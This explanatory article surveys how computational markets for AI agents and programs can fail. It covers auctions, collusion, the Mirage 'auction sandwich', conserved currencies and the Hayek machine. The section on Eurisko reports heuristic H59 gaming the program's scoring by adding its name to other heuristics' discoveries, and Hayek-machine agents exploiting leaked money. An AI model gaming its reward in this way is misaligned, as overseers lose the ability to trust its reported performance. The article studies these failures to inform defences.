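# Security failures of markets that allocate computing power and tasks among AI agents

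## Markets inside computer systems and the ways they can fail

A computational market allocates processor time, memory or software services by letting users or their programs bid for them. Computer scientists have proposed and built such markets since the 1960s, at first for people competing for hours on a single machine. The idea matters again because many buyers of computing are now AI agents. These are programs, usually built on a large language model, that choose, bid, set prices or pay on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal).

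Suppose three agents send requests at the same moment to a group of processors that can start only one request at a time. Going first instead of last is worth 10 cents to the principal of a support agent with a customer waiting, 7 cents to that of a coding agent, and 4 cents to that of an archive agent summarising old documents overnight. A plain queue starts requests in the order they arrive, so the archive agent may well go first. If each agent instead states its figure and the highest goes first, the support agent can answer its customer before the archive agent starts.

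In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) design a market of this kind for companies that serve language models. They multiply each request's value by the fraction of the other requests served after it, so the first request counts in full and the last counts for nothing. With the archive agent first and the support agent last, the three principals together get 4 + 3.5 + 0 = 7.5 cents of value. Ordering by bid gives 10 + 3.5 + 0 = 13.5 cents. This total, before any payments between the participants, is called the welfare of an allocation.

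In experiments, the auction raised welfare by 12 to 18.6 percent over an ordering that ignored bids when the value of each request was independent of the others, and by up to 100 percent when it was not. Processors save work when requests with the same opening text run back to back, but a strict highest-bid-first order broke up those runs and lengthened average delays as much as twelvefold. The design therefore lets bids reorder whole groups of similar requests but never split them, which kept about 80 percent of the strict order's welfare with almost no loss of speed. The design has been tested only in experiments, and no provider sells computing this way.

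### Why a price might beat a queue

The classic argument for such markets comes from Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988). An operating system schedules work by fixed, general rules. No central scheduler can gather all the facts about how urgent each task is and what it could use in place of a scarce resource, because those facts are scattered among thousands of programmers and their programs. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Miller and Drexler argue that prices make it unnecessary to gather them. A program facing a high price for processor time has reason to postpone its low-value work, even without information about who else wants the processor or why. It need only take on work that sells for more than the inputs cost.

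One application of these markets is deciding whether a program should store a result or recompute it on each request. Storing is cheaper when the hourly rent for the memory is less than the cost of recomputing the result multiplied by the number of requests per hour. If recomputing costs 2 cents and three requests arrive each hour, the program should store the result as long as the memory rents for less than 6 cents an hour. When memory becomes scarce and its price rises, programs across the system drop their least useful stored results without anyone having to list which ones to delete.

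Miller and Drexler's example of what goes wrong without prices is the round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn. If two programs run one process each, each program gets half the processor's time. If one of them starts eight more processes, it has nine of the ten and gets 90 percent of the time. The other program's best response is to do the same, and soon the machine is full of processes that exist only to claim turns. Miller and Drexler compare this to a common pasture that every herder has reason to overgraze. If processor time has a price, a program with nine processes pays for all the time they use, so it gains nothing by splitting up a job.

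The example shows a weakness of round-robin scheduling more than of central scheduling in general. An operator could also remove the temptation by giving equal shares to users instead of processes, although a user could then get a larger share by registering twice. Miller and Drexler did not want prices everywhere. Each trade requires accounting and negotiation, and for small enough tasks that overhead outweighs any gain, so they expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

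The evidence available in 1988 suggested that programs could trade competently. In laboratory markets where people could only bid and accept, prices quickly settled near the level that is optimal in economic theory, and Spencer Star got similar efficiency from software traders with simple decision rules. These results suggest that simple traders can find a price, but they don't cover traders who try to distort it.

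### The agoric proposal

Miller and Drexler called their approach agoric, from the Greek word for marketplace. An agoric system is a software system in which programs own, buy and sell resources and services. It depends on protected data, controlled access and owned resources.

Protected data means that no program can read or alter another's contents. Without this protection, other programs could steal a seller's valuable code, and no program could rely on its own future behaviour or another's.

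Controlled access, which computer scientists call capability security, means that a program can contact another only if it created the other program, its own creator gave it the connection, or a program that already had the connection passed it on. Small programs then don't have to check the origin of every message.

When resources are owned, each block of memory or slice of processor time belongs to somebody, who can keep it or sell it. Round-robin scheduling has no such owners. Ownership makes each program pay for its own activity, which is meant to keep out parasitic programs that consume without producing.

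These protections have to be built into the underlying system. Miller and Drexler point out that security means preventing programs from doing certain things, and a layer added later to an insecure system takes no abilities away from the programs underneath it. Those programs can ignore the layer and interfere with whatever runs inside it. A market has the same weakness if its rules bind only the programs that choose to use it.

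Researchers built related working systems. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) ran a market for idle workstations on a network and used money as a form of priority. Nisan (1998) built several kinds of auction for idle processors across the internet. Neither approach became the normal way to run computers.

### What a market needs

When the support agent buys an hour of processor time, it uses every part of the market. It needs money that the seller accepts and nobody can forge. In 1988 Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way to exchange money between mutually untrusted machines without a trusted third machine acting as a bank. The agent submits a bid stating the resource and the price it offers. A clearing rule picks the winning bids, and a payment rule sets what each winner owes, which may differ from its bid. Economists call the rules that turn bids into an allocation and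 payments a mechanism.

The next step is delivery, when the seller has to run the work on the hardware it promised. The buyer usually sees only the result. Identity ties the bid, the payment and the delivery to particular parties, so that someone can be held responsible for the bargain. Reputation lets others consider those parties' past conduct in the next sale. Miller and Drexler saw that a record of bad conduct is useless where a cheat can easily take a new name, so they proposed relying on good records instead, with newcomers posting a cash bond until they had earned one. The bond depends on an outsider whom both sides trust to hold the money and judge the work.

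An attacker can target any of these parts, and securing one does not protect the rest. For example, a flawless auction can still sell an hour of computing time on a machine that does not exist.

### Auctions and truthful bids

Suppose the three agents now compete for one whole processor-hour, worth $10 to the support agent, $7 to the coding agent and $4 to the archive agent.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The support agent gains nothing by bidding $10, so it tries to guess what the others will offer and bid slightly more. If it guesses too low and bids $5.50 while the coding agent bids $6, the coding agent wins the hour despite valuing it less, and welfare falls from $10 to $7.

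In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid what the hour is worth to them, the support agent wins and pays $7 for an hour it values at $10, a gain of $3. Any other bid above $7 would win at the same price, and any bid below $7 would lose the auction and the $3 gain. If the highest rival bid were $12, the support agent could win only by paying $2 more than the hour is worth to it. Because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, the agent does best by bidding what the hour is worth to it, whatever the others bid.

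A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting what a resource is worth to it. This is useful for software agents because they don't need to model their rivals. But the guarantee may cover only a single round of bidding. Harris and colleagues use a payment rule that makes truthful bidding optimal within each batch of requests, but they observe that an agent with a fixed budget may run out of money too early if it bids truthfully in every batch. They had to design a separate bidding program to spread the budget over time.

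A double auction has competing sellers as well as competing buyers. Suppose three sellers each offer one hour, with reserve prices (the lowest they will accept) of $3, $5 and $8. The buyers who value an hour at $10 and $7 can trade with the sellers asking $3 and $5, while the $4 buyer and the $8 seller do not trade. Any price from $5 to $7 clears this market, and a common rule takes the midpoint, $6. That rule is not strategyproof. If the coding agent claims that the hour is worth only $5.50, it still trades, the midpoint drops to $5.25, and it saves 75 cents. If it bids below $5, it loses the hour.

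### Four kinds of failure

The coding agent's false report is manipulation by one participant acting alone and within the rules. Better payment rules can often remove the reward for it.

They do much less against collusion, in which competitors keep prices away from the competitive level for their joint benefit, with or without an explicit agreement. In the earlier second-price auction, if the coding agent stays out, the support agent pays $4 instead of $7, and the two can split the $3 saving at the seller's expense. The auction is still strategyproof, because the definition concerns only what one participant can gain alone.

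Participants can also cheat by lying about their identity or their goods. A seller in that auction could enter a bid of $9.90 under an invented name, raising the support agent's payment from $7 to $9.90. Or it could take the $7 and deliver a slower machine than it advertised. No pricing formula can detect either fraud, because it takes the bids and the goods as given.

Markets can also become unstable when nobody intends any harm. Suppose a hundred agents are split evenly between two pools of processors, the price in each pool rises with its load, and every agent moves to whichever pool was cheaper in the previous round. While the split is even, the prices match and nobody moves. But one extra request in the first pool raises its price slightly, and all fifty of its agents move to the second. The second pool is now overloaded and more expensive, so in the next round all hundred agents move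 to the first, and the swing repeats. Delays or randomness in real agents' responses would soften the effect, but the example shows how honest, individually sensible choices can make prices useless.

These price swings are a security problem because an attacker can provoke them. When nobody does, engineers can reasonably treat them as a performance problem. In the example, the attacker sends one request, and the hundred honest agents cause the rest of the disturbance. Computer security ordinarily aims to keep a service available to its users, and a price that jumps beyond an agent's budget shuts that agent out just as a flood of junk traffic would. The victim also cannot simply wait for the price to fall, because a program that must buy processor time to run has to buy it even to work out how to respond.

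Drexler and Miller, who originated the proposal, knew of the danger in some form. *Incentive Engineering* (1988) works out how a market might allocate processor time through bids that rise automatically until they succeed, and storage by charging rent for memory. Their other paper warns that such schemes raise "the threat of strategic instabilities".

### How providers sell computing in 2026

According to Harris and colleagues, most major companies that run large language models sell priority through fixed-price tiers, typically two or three, rather than by auction. The companies' own documents are broadly consistent with this.

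Google's *Flex inference* lists four service options: Standard, Priority, Flex and Batch. Priority costs 75 to 100 percent more than Standard and answers in seconds. Flex and Batch each cost half as much as Standard. Flex runs on spare capacity that Google can withdraw, with a target wait of 1 to 15 minutes, while Batch may take up to a day. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) recommends Flex for agents that browse or "think" in the background. Microsoft's *Use Flex processing with Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models (preview)* (2026) describes a similar half-price option for work that can wait, and xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a priority level that moves requests ahead of standard traffic for a premium.

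OpenAI renamed its priority service Fast mode in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, the service costs twice the standard rate for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and some newer models also have an Ultrafast mode. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, only organisations with an existing commitment can use its Priority tier. Anthropic no longer sells these commitments, so new customers choose between Standard and Batch. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Batch at half the Standard rate.

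These are posted prices that do not change from minute to minute with demand. An agent whose request is worth five times the standard rate cannot bid that much. When a customer's traffic exceeds its priority limits, Google serves the overflow at the Standard tier, and OpenAI may do the same when a customer's traffic rises too fast. The advantage of posted prices is that bidders have no clearing price to manipulate. Buyers must still trust the provider to deliver the service they paid for. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $16 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and $80 per million output tokens, with a commitment to 99.9 percent uptime but none on speed. Each response names the tier that served it, and a buyer can check the service only by reading that label and timing the response.

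Companies are building more market-like arrangements. Forward Market Design's *The Race to Build Compute Markets* describes startups, intermediaries and new exchanges competing to connect processor owners with users, while the largest cloud companies own their hardware and sell directly.

Agents already spend money on their own. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that developers give agents funded wallets, which the agents use to buy computing power, live data and code tools. It also reports that more than 87 percent of payments through x402, a protocol for automatic online payment, were under 10 cents. The headline count of over 138 million payments on one blockchain is a poor guide to the size of this trade, however. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies about 85 percent of the payments it examined on that blockchain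 as fictitious or internal to a linked group of wallets. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) attributes at most 7.5 percent of the value of screened x402 commerce to agents.

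## Internal money and programs that live off it without doing useful work

Charging for processor time restrains a program only if the program cannot create its own money. The best-known system in which programs could do this is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Eurisko searched for new ideas by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics dealt with a subject such as set theory or circuit design. Others worked on the heuristics themselves, creating new ones from old and rating how interesting the results were. As Miller and Drexler (1988) explain in *Comparative Ecology*, these ratings determined how much processor time each heuristic received. A high rating therefore entitled a heuristic to more processor time, and the heuristics that gave ratings could give high ones without limit.

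### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

Eurisko was good at finding loopholes. It designed the winning fleets for a national space-war game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic called H59 that exploited a loophole in the Eurisko program's scoring. H59's score quickly rose to 999 out of 1,000, and Lenat's group monitored it to find out why it scored so well. Whenever Eurisko produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The credit then raised H59's score, although H59 had contributed nothing to the conjecture.

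This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He finally moved a small amount of code into a layer that the heuristics could not modify.

Miller and Drexler argue that a small protected layer is not enough. Parasites can exploit any heuristic outside it that can still assign value, so the layer has to contain all such heuristics, which then stop improving. These heuristics were fixed in Eurisko's predecessor, AM, and Lenat built Eurisko largely to let them evolve with everything else. Freezing them gave up much of that flexibility.

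Banning programs from rating themselves would not solve the problem either, because programs can reward each other. Suppose one judge rates a program at 90 and another rates it at 10. If each judge makes half of the ratings, the program averages 50. The program then gives some of its processor time to the favourable judge, which lets that judge run more often. If that judge now makes three quarters of the ratings, the program's average rises to 70.

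Miller and Drexler call this payment a kickback. It gives more influence to a judge that already favours the program, whereas a bribe would change the judge's opinion. Neither side has to plan the arrangement, because programs that happen to pay the judges that favour them gain resources and spread. Miller and Drexler predicted such kickbacks from evolutionary reasoning, while H59's self-crediting actually happened.

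### A currency that programs cannot create

Miller and Drexler proposed replacing ratings with a currency that programs can earn and spend but not create. A heuristic would pay for processor time and help from other heuristics, and charge for its own services.

Suppose two programs hold 10 units each. In every round they pay each other 5 units for worthless services, and each pays 1 unit for processor time. The payments between them settle at the same moment and cancel out, so the pair loses 2 units a round and runs out after 10 rounds. If each program could instead award the other 5 units of new credit every round, the pair would gain 10 units a round and spend 2, so it would never run out. It would hold 28 units after one round and 100 after ten.

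The conservation rule works without any information about what the programs do, even if twenty of them pass money around in a complicated pattern. A group that spends 2 units a round can survive only if outsiders pay it at least 2 units a round.

In Miller and Drexler's design, the money comes from outside funders, ultimately the system's users, who pay for end results. Like Lenat's protected layer, the funders act as judges that the programs cannot modify, but they don't have to judge the intermediate steps. Heuristics inside the system can invest in other heuristics that they predict will be useful, and a heuristic's creators earn a royalty each time another program uses it.

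Conserving money would not alone have stopped H59, though. If two real discoverers should share a royalty of 10 units, a program that can add its name to their list takes part of the 10 without creating any money. Miller and Drexler's design addresses this with property rules under which creators agree on their shares beforehand and no program can alter another's data.

### Paying programs that learn

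Miller and Drexler did not build their market version of Eurisko, but other researchers were using payments to solve a related problem in machine learning. When a reward comes only after a long series of actions, a learning system has to determine which of them helped produce it.

John Holland's answer, the bucket brigade, had simple if-then rules bid for the chance to post messages that other rules could act on. A winning rule paid its bid to the rules whose earlier messages had allowed it to bid, and the rules active at the end shared the reward. Over many runs, some of the reward passed back to the rules that had acted early.

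In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) trace the weakness of this scheme to the shared reward. Suppose two rules reliably earn 12 units, or 6 each. A third rule becomes active at the same time and interferes, so the reward arrives only 80 percent of the time. The average reward falls to 9.6 units, and the third rule gets a third of it, 3.2 units, even though it made the system worse. Baum and Durdanovic report that such systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

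Eric Baum's alternative was the Hayek machine, named after the economist. It follows principles that Baum and Durdanovic credit partly to Miller and Drexler. Everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. (An agent here is a short evolved program, much simpler than a language model.)

The machine satisfies these conditions by selling control of the whole simulated world to one agent at a time. Each agent works out what it would do with the world and estimates the value of the result. It bids that estimate or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, and then collects any reward and the next winner's bid. An owner can keep the world at no cost by outbidding everyone else, because it would be paying itself.

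For example, suppose the machine earns 10 units for copying a stack of coloured blocks. One agent buys control for 2 units, clears away some misplaced blocks and sells control for 5. The buyer adds the right blocks and sells control for 9 to a third agent, which declares the task finished and collects the 10. The three agents make profits of 3, 4 and 1. An agent that bought control and then knocked over a half-built stack would find no buyer at a good price. A program like H59 could not claim a share of the reward without buying control.

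Successful agents create mutated copies of themselves, give each copy starting money from their own wealth, and take a share of its later profits. The machine removes agents whose wealth falls below their starting money. It also charges a very small tax on each instruction an agent runs.

In the best run, the Hayek machine solved almost 90 percent of block-copying problems with 200 blocks in the target stack, using chains of hundreds of agents and a reward that came only at the end. Baum and Durdanovic could not get other learning methods past 8 blocks. Across all runs, the machine also solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in a commercial sliding-car game, while genetic programming solved none. On Rubik's cube, it got about halfway and then stopped improving.

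Baum and Durdanovic also broke their own rules to see what would happen:

| Change to the rules | Result |
|---|---|
| New money entered the system, on purpose or through a bug | Agents learned to exploit the source of money and stopped cooperating on the task |
| The tax took money out too fast | The economy collapsed to essentially random agents |
| The winner was drawn by lot, with higher bids getting better odds | The machine never solved problems of more than six blocks |

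Researchers working on Holland's systems had recommended choosing winners by lottery. A lottery violates property rights because an owner can't be sure of keeping the world by outbidding everyone else.

These experiments are stronger evidence for the money rules than the comparison with other methods. The 200-block result also depended on a function the researchers wrote to count correctly placed blocks. Without it, the machine managed about 50 blocks. The tests were also easier than many real markets, because the reward depended on whether the stack matched the target, and no agent could earn it by fooling whoever paid it.

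The rules also exclude some useful arrangements. An agent goes broke if it regularly pays more for control than the next agent pays it, so a chain survives only if bids tend to rise from one agent to the next. Some programs a person could write would solve the problem but fail this test. This limited the first version of the machine. Baum (1999) reports in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that it learned to solve block problems of any size when it received extra rewards for partial progress, but Baum and Durdanovic explain that it could not solve large problems without those rewards.

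*Economy of Minds* later extended the Hayek machine to language-model agents that share one fixed model and differ in their prompts, bids and wealth. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the researchers used it on tasks in mathematics, finance, scientific research and computer hardware design.

### Sharing the rent on a program in memory

*Incentive Engineering* uses conserved money to clear unused programs and data out of memory. The owner of the memory charges rent at a rate set by auction and evicts any program that fails to pay. A frequently used program can pay from its usage fees, while one that its clients need only in rare emergencies charges them a regular retainer to stay available.

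Rent solves a known problem in networks that span several companies. Suppose three companies each store a program that refers to the next one in a ring, and nobody else uses any of them. Each company keeps its program because another program still refers to it. With rent, the ring has no income and soon loses its space, just as the two programs paying each other 5 units ran out of money. None of the companies has to give the others access to its data.

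Programs with several clients are harder to handle. Suppose a program's rent is 12 units and it charges each of its four clients 3 units. Each client does better if only the others pay. A client that pays has higher costs than a competitor that uses the program for free, and it will eventually lose business to that competitor.

Clients can also hide how many of them there are. If three of the four connect through a middleman, the program counts only two clients and charges each 6 units. The three behind the middleman pay 2 each, and the fourth pays 6. Drexler and Miller saw no economical way to ban middlemen, since there are many legitimate reasons for programs to pass requests along.

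The proposed dividend algorithm treats a retainer as an investment. The program adds a surcharge to every use and returns the money to the clients that paid the retainer, in proportion to what each put in. In a simplified example, one of four clients pays the whole retainer of 12 units, and each of the four then uses the program three times. With a surcharge of 1 unit, every client pays 3 units in surcharges. The investor gets its 12 units back, so its net cost is also 3. The other clients gain nothing by refusing to pay the retainer or by hiding behind a middleman, because each use still carries the surcharge.

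This works only if the program can predict how often clients will use it. With six uses instead of twelve, the investor would recover only half its money, so the surcharge should have been 2 units. The clients know most about their future use, but they have reasons to lie. If the program splits the rent equally and averages their forecasts, heavy users will predict very high demand to push the surcharge towards zero, and light users will predict none, because a high surcharge brings them larger dividends from the others.

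The full algorithm is meant to make accurate forecasts pay. Clients' gains and losses from forecasting add up to zero, so a client that misjudges its own use should lose money, on average, to those that judge theirs correctly. But Drexler and Miller acknowledge several gaps:

- A client that knows which way the others' forecasts are wrong, and by how much, can profit by distorting its own. They expect clients to have this information only rarely.
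- Occasional users may find that taking part costs more than it is worth.
- A new program has no usage history from which to make a first forecast.
- The program that runs the dividend accounts has a direct incentive to embezzle from them or misreport its earnings.

One proposal for dealing with embezzlement is that programs use standard accounting components that recognise and trust each other. Clients then depend on those components being honest and impossible to impersonate.

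### Worthless work that still gets paid

The storage scheme evicts programs that nobody pays for, but a program can avoid eviction by deceiving someone into paying. If the two programs that pay each other 5 units persuade a wealthy buyer to spend 2 units a round on reports it never reads, they can keep running for as long as the buyer has money, even though all the accounts balance and no program has created any currency.

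Miller and Drexler accepted that conserved money does not prevent fraud. To detect all fraud automatically, a system would need to understand every kind of promise one program can make to another and recognise when a seller had broken one. They expected buyers to provide most of the protection. Dishonest sellers would do well at first, but careful buyers would switch to other sellers and warn others, until honest selling became more profitable.

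That depends on buyers noticing the fraud at a reasonable cost. Suppose one in five 10-cent answers from a seller is worthless. A perfect check before payment would save the buyer an average of 2 cents per answer, so a 3-cent check isn't worth making for that saving alone. Miller and Drexler themselves note that checking can be expensive and that buyers often deal with a seller only once. A group of buyers could share the cost of testing a seller, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

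New participants are another weak point, because they need money before they can earn any. New agents in the Hayek machine get this money from a parent agent, which bears the loss if they fail. When Baum instead gave new agents money from outside the system, the population learned to live off it. The auction system Mirage issued its own virtual currency for buying time on a shared network of sensors. An operator that does this has to decide who receives new money and when.

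Conserving money also doesn't protect a marketplace that treats sales as a sign of quality. The two programs paying each other 5 units record 10 units of sales every round, so after ten rounds they have recorded 100 units and paid only 20 units for processor time. Payments can circulate among linked wallets in an agent marketplace in the same way. If the marketplace ranks sellers by sales, the scheme makes money once the higher ranking brings in more than 20 units of profit from real customers.

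## How users gamed real auctions for machine time

A market can reward dishonest bids even if nobody can forge its money. The best-documented example is Mirage, an auction for time on 148 small wireless sensors, or nodes, in the ceiling of Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley, California. Researchers from universities and companies used the nodes for experiments, and from 9 December 2004 they could access them only by bidding.

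Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005) report in *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* that 18 research projects registered in the first four months, and 11 of them received a total of 312,148 node-hours (a node-hour is one machine used for one hour). Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005) report in *Mirage* that the projects' bids ranged from 0.000332 to 3.43 units of virtual currency per node-hour, a factor of about ten thousand.

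The operators knew their auction was not strategyproof. They used it anyway because they had no strategyproof design that was fast enough, and because they wanted to see whether real users would try to game it.

### How Mirage sold time

A Mirage bid specified the number and type of nodes, a radio frequency range, a length of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 hours, a range of start times, and the most the user would pay. For example, a user could offer 99 units for any 64 nodes with temperature and humidity sensors, for any 4 consecutive hours in the next 24. Such packages mattered because a researcher testing a 64-node network has little use for 8 nodes. Economists call an auction for packages combinatorial.

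Finding the most valuable set of packages that fit together can take impractically long, so Mirage used a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never reconsiders. Every hour it divided each bid by the number of node-hours requested and sorted the bids by the result, from highest to lowest. The 99-unit bid covers 256 node-hours, so it would rank at 0.39 units per node-hour. Mirage then went down the list and accepted every bid that still fitted into the free time. Winners paid what they had bid.

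Users could not create or earn currency. An administrator gave most projects 1,000 units each and two projects inside the laboratory 2,000 each. The winners' payments went back to all the accounts in the same proportions. If all 18 registered projects held accounts on these terms, a payment of 200 units returned 10 to each ordinary project, including those that never bid. A project that did not bid during a busy period therefore built up money to spend later.

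Mirage also taxed savings. Every four hours, it took 5 percent of any savings above an account's starting amount and shared the proceeds among all accounts, according to *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008). Without the tax, heavy users, such as one project that used 36 percent of the node-hours, would have been short of money even in quiet weeks, while idle projects kept theirs. The operators chose the rate so that an empty account would recover half its balance within a few days and all of it in a week.

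### Low bids and late changes

At first, every user could see all pending bids. One user often offered 1 or 2 units when nobody else was bidding. This does no harm if there are enough nodes for everyone, but a seller who wanted a profit would need a reserve price.

*Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems* (Ng, 2011) reports that most users bid once and logged out. Some changed their bid once, and only a few stayed online to beat the others narrowly at the last minute. Logging out can reduce welfare if a competitor arrives before the next hourly clearing. Suppose a package is worth 50 units to one user, who bids 2, and 10 units to another, who then bids 5. The first user could raise the offer until the second gives up, but if the first has logged out, the second gets the package and welfare falls from 50 units to 10.

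In auctions for single items, a proxy program can raise a user's bid automatically up to a limit. Ng and colleagues doubted that proxies would work well for packages of items, because a proxy would have to run the whole clearing calculation to know how far to raise a bid.

### Asking for less time to get in first

The third strategy did much more damage. Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead. Before the April 2005 deadline for SenSys, a conference on sensor networks, users had usually bought all 72 hours, so only one new hour came on sale each hour. A 16-hour request could fit once 16 new hours had accumulated, but a 32-hour request had to wait for 32. A 16-hour bid of 0.01 per node-hour could therefore win the time before a 32-hour bid of 3 per node-hour became eligible.

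Other users could respond by asking for 8 hours, then 4. Winning blocks shrank to 2 hours, and AuYoung and colleagues observed that no request for more time could succeed under heavy load. Each user lost the advantage of a shorter request as soon as rivals copied it, and by then nobody could book the nodes overnight for a long experiment.

On 29 March 2005, the operators began hiding pending bids, which discouraged the first two strategies. They also extended the sales period to 104 hours but required every block to start within the first 72, so each new starting hour had enough hours after it for the longest block. Requests for 16 and 32 hours now became eligible at the same moment, and the price per node-hour decided between them, which ended the race towards shorter blocks.

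### The auction sandwich

On 2 April, four days after the change, a user beat a much larger bid with three small ones. According to Chun and colleagues, the user who discovered this technique had also discovered the trick with shorter blocks.

With the deadline close, the other users were all asking for the testbed's full set of 97 larger nodes. If anyone took even one of those nodes, none of their bids would fit. These were the bids in the published example:

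| Bidder | Offer (units) | Nodes | Hours | Offer per node-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 1,590 | 97 | 32 | 0.512 |
| Attacker | 130 | 40 | 4 | 0.813 |
| Attacker | 5 | 24 | 4 | 0.052 |
| Attacker | 1 | 33 | 4 | 0.008 |

The attacker's 130-unit bid ranked first and won 40 nodes. The rival's bid ranked second but was for all 97 nodes, so the algorithm skipped it. The attacker's other two bids then won the remaining 57 nodes for 6 units.

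In total, the attacker paid 136 units for 388 node-hours, an average of 0.35, and beat a rival offering 0.512. (The papers of 2005 and 2008 misprint the rival's figure as 0.0512, which makes the attacker look like the higher bidder. Ng corrects it.)

A single bid for all 97 nodes for four hours would have needed about 199 units to outrank the rival, so splitting the request saved about 63 units. During those four hours, Mirage collected 34 units an hour for nodes on which the rival had offered almost 50 an hour.

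The attack could have been far cheaper, at 4 units in total. A bid of 3 units for one node for 4 hours is worth 0.75 per node-hour, so it would also have outranked the rival, and it would have left fewer than 97 nodes free. Another unit would then have bought the other 96 nodes, as long as nobody else wanted 96 or fewer.

Hiding pending bids did not prevent this, because the attacker didn't need to see the rival's bid. Mirage still published past winning bids to help users judge prices, and those showed the going rate and the demand for all 97 nodes. The longer sales period did not help either, because the weakness was in the greedy algorithm.

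Ng and colleagues proposed several fixes. A slower optimisation program could run alongside the greedy algorithm, and Mirage could use whichever result was better. The operators could also limit each user to one pending bid, although this would inconvenience someone with two real experiments. They could charge a fee for every bid and revision to discourage low opening bids.

AuYoung and colleagues describe a version of the clearing procedure that runs the greedy algorithm ten times, with the top bids in different orders, and keeps the best result. This should defeat the published sandwich, because an order that starts with the rival's bid yields 1,590 units instead of 136.

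Better payment rules were harder to introduce. VCG payments charge each winner the loss its bid causes to the others. Computing them requires finding the exact best allocation, which Mirage could not count on doing within the hour. Ng later designed Roller, a faster mechanism in which users do best by truthfully reporting a package's value and size. That guarantee assumes each user wants only one package at a time, so it does not cover a user who splits one request into three bids, as the attacker did.

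### How much the gaming mattered

Chun and colleagues concluded that users try hardest to game an auction when demand is heaviest, which is also when a good allocation matters most. Most of Mirage's users knew each other, but that did little to restrain them. Ng reports that once some users gained an edge, many others began gaming the auction too.

The operators did not measure how much this reduced welfare. They published figures for only one sandwich, and the four-month record contains only 322 bids. They also could not work out how well a queue would have served the same users, because those users would have made different requests under different rules.

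AuYoung, Vahdat and Snoeren studied that question through simulation in *Evaluating the Impact of Inaccurate Information in Utility-Based Scheduling*. They used 15 months of later Mirage records, from July 2006 to October 2007, and records from a supercomputer. On the Mirage data, with accurate bids, Mirage's greedy algorithm delivered 1.1 to 1.8 times as much value as a queue under heavy load but made no difference under light load.

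They then added errors to the bids. Assuming users misjudge the value of their jobs no more than they misjudge running times, bidding still delivered 20 to 100 percent more value than a queue across the two data sets. In the worst case, it delivered only about half as much value as the queue.

These errors came from confusion or unequal wealth. The simulated users did not shorten or split their requests to exploit the algorithm, so the results are better evidence of how the auction performs when honest users make mistakes than when users look for loopholes.

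### Bellagio and the problem of free alternatives

Members of the same research group also built Bellagio, an auction for PlanetLab, a worldwide research network of more than 800 machines. PlanetLab divided each machine equally among its active users, and so many users were active before conference deadlines that the network became almost unusable.

From February 2005, Bellagio sold extra processor time every four hours, up to a week in advance. It kept Mirage's package bids and greedy algorithm but changed how it distributed money. Each site started with 100 units of currency for every machine it contributed. The operators later sent the auction's revenue to the owners of the machines that buyers had won, which gave sites a reason to contribute useful machines.

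Bidding was optional, though. On a machine with 10 active users, a user got 10 percent of the processor for free, and buying everything Bellagio offered raised that share to 25 percent. Bellagio received only 23 bids, and the operators took it offline that summer.

AuYoung and colleagues blame the free alternative rather than the auction. Many experiments were also short of memory or disk speed, which extra processor time could not fix. All the gaming they describe happened on Mirage, but this is weak evidence that Bellagio was more secure, because its users had little to gain from manipulating it.

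Delay deterred users of both systems. About 10 percent of Mirage's bids could not wait an hour for the next clearing. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* (2007) reports that some users could not or would not accept the uncertainty of an auction, and it proposes letting them buy time instantly at a higher price. Holding auctions more often would also shorten the wait, but each would have fewer bids to compare.

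### Tycoon and bidding for a share

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard took a different approach with Tycoon, which has no packages and no single winner. As Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues, in *Tycoon*, explain, each machine runs its own auction. A user deposits credits and chooses how many seconds they should last. The user's share of the machine is then

share = own spending rate ÷ total spending rate of all users.

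In Tycoon, if one user deposits 10 credits to last 1,000 seconds and another deposits 30 for the same period, they get 25 and 75 percent of the processor. The system recalculates the shares every 10 seconds, and users who don't use their full share pay less. A bid stays in force until the money runs out, so users don't have to keep bidding by hand. In a test on a 22-machine cluster, a user cut the spending period from 30,000 seconds to 300, and their image-rendering job sped up about 20 seconds later.

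This design prevents the sandwich attack. Every bid above a small minimum gets a share, so one bid cannot shut out another by taking a single node. Splitting a bid doesn't help either, since three bids of 10 credits together buy the same share as one bid of 30.

Users can still gain by underbidding. A user who is alone on a machine gets all of it for the smallest possible bid, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that Tycoon is therefore not strategyproof. They add that a user with competition does best by bidding the resource's true value, but this is not generally correct when unspent credits are useful elsewhere. Suppose a whole machine is worth 100 credits to a user and the others bid 25 in total. A bid of 100 buys 80 percent of the machine, worth 80 credits, for a loss of 20. A bid of 25 buys half, worth 50 credits, for a gain of 25, the most the user can make.

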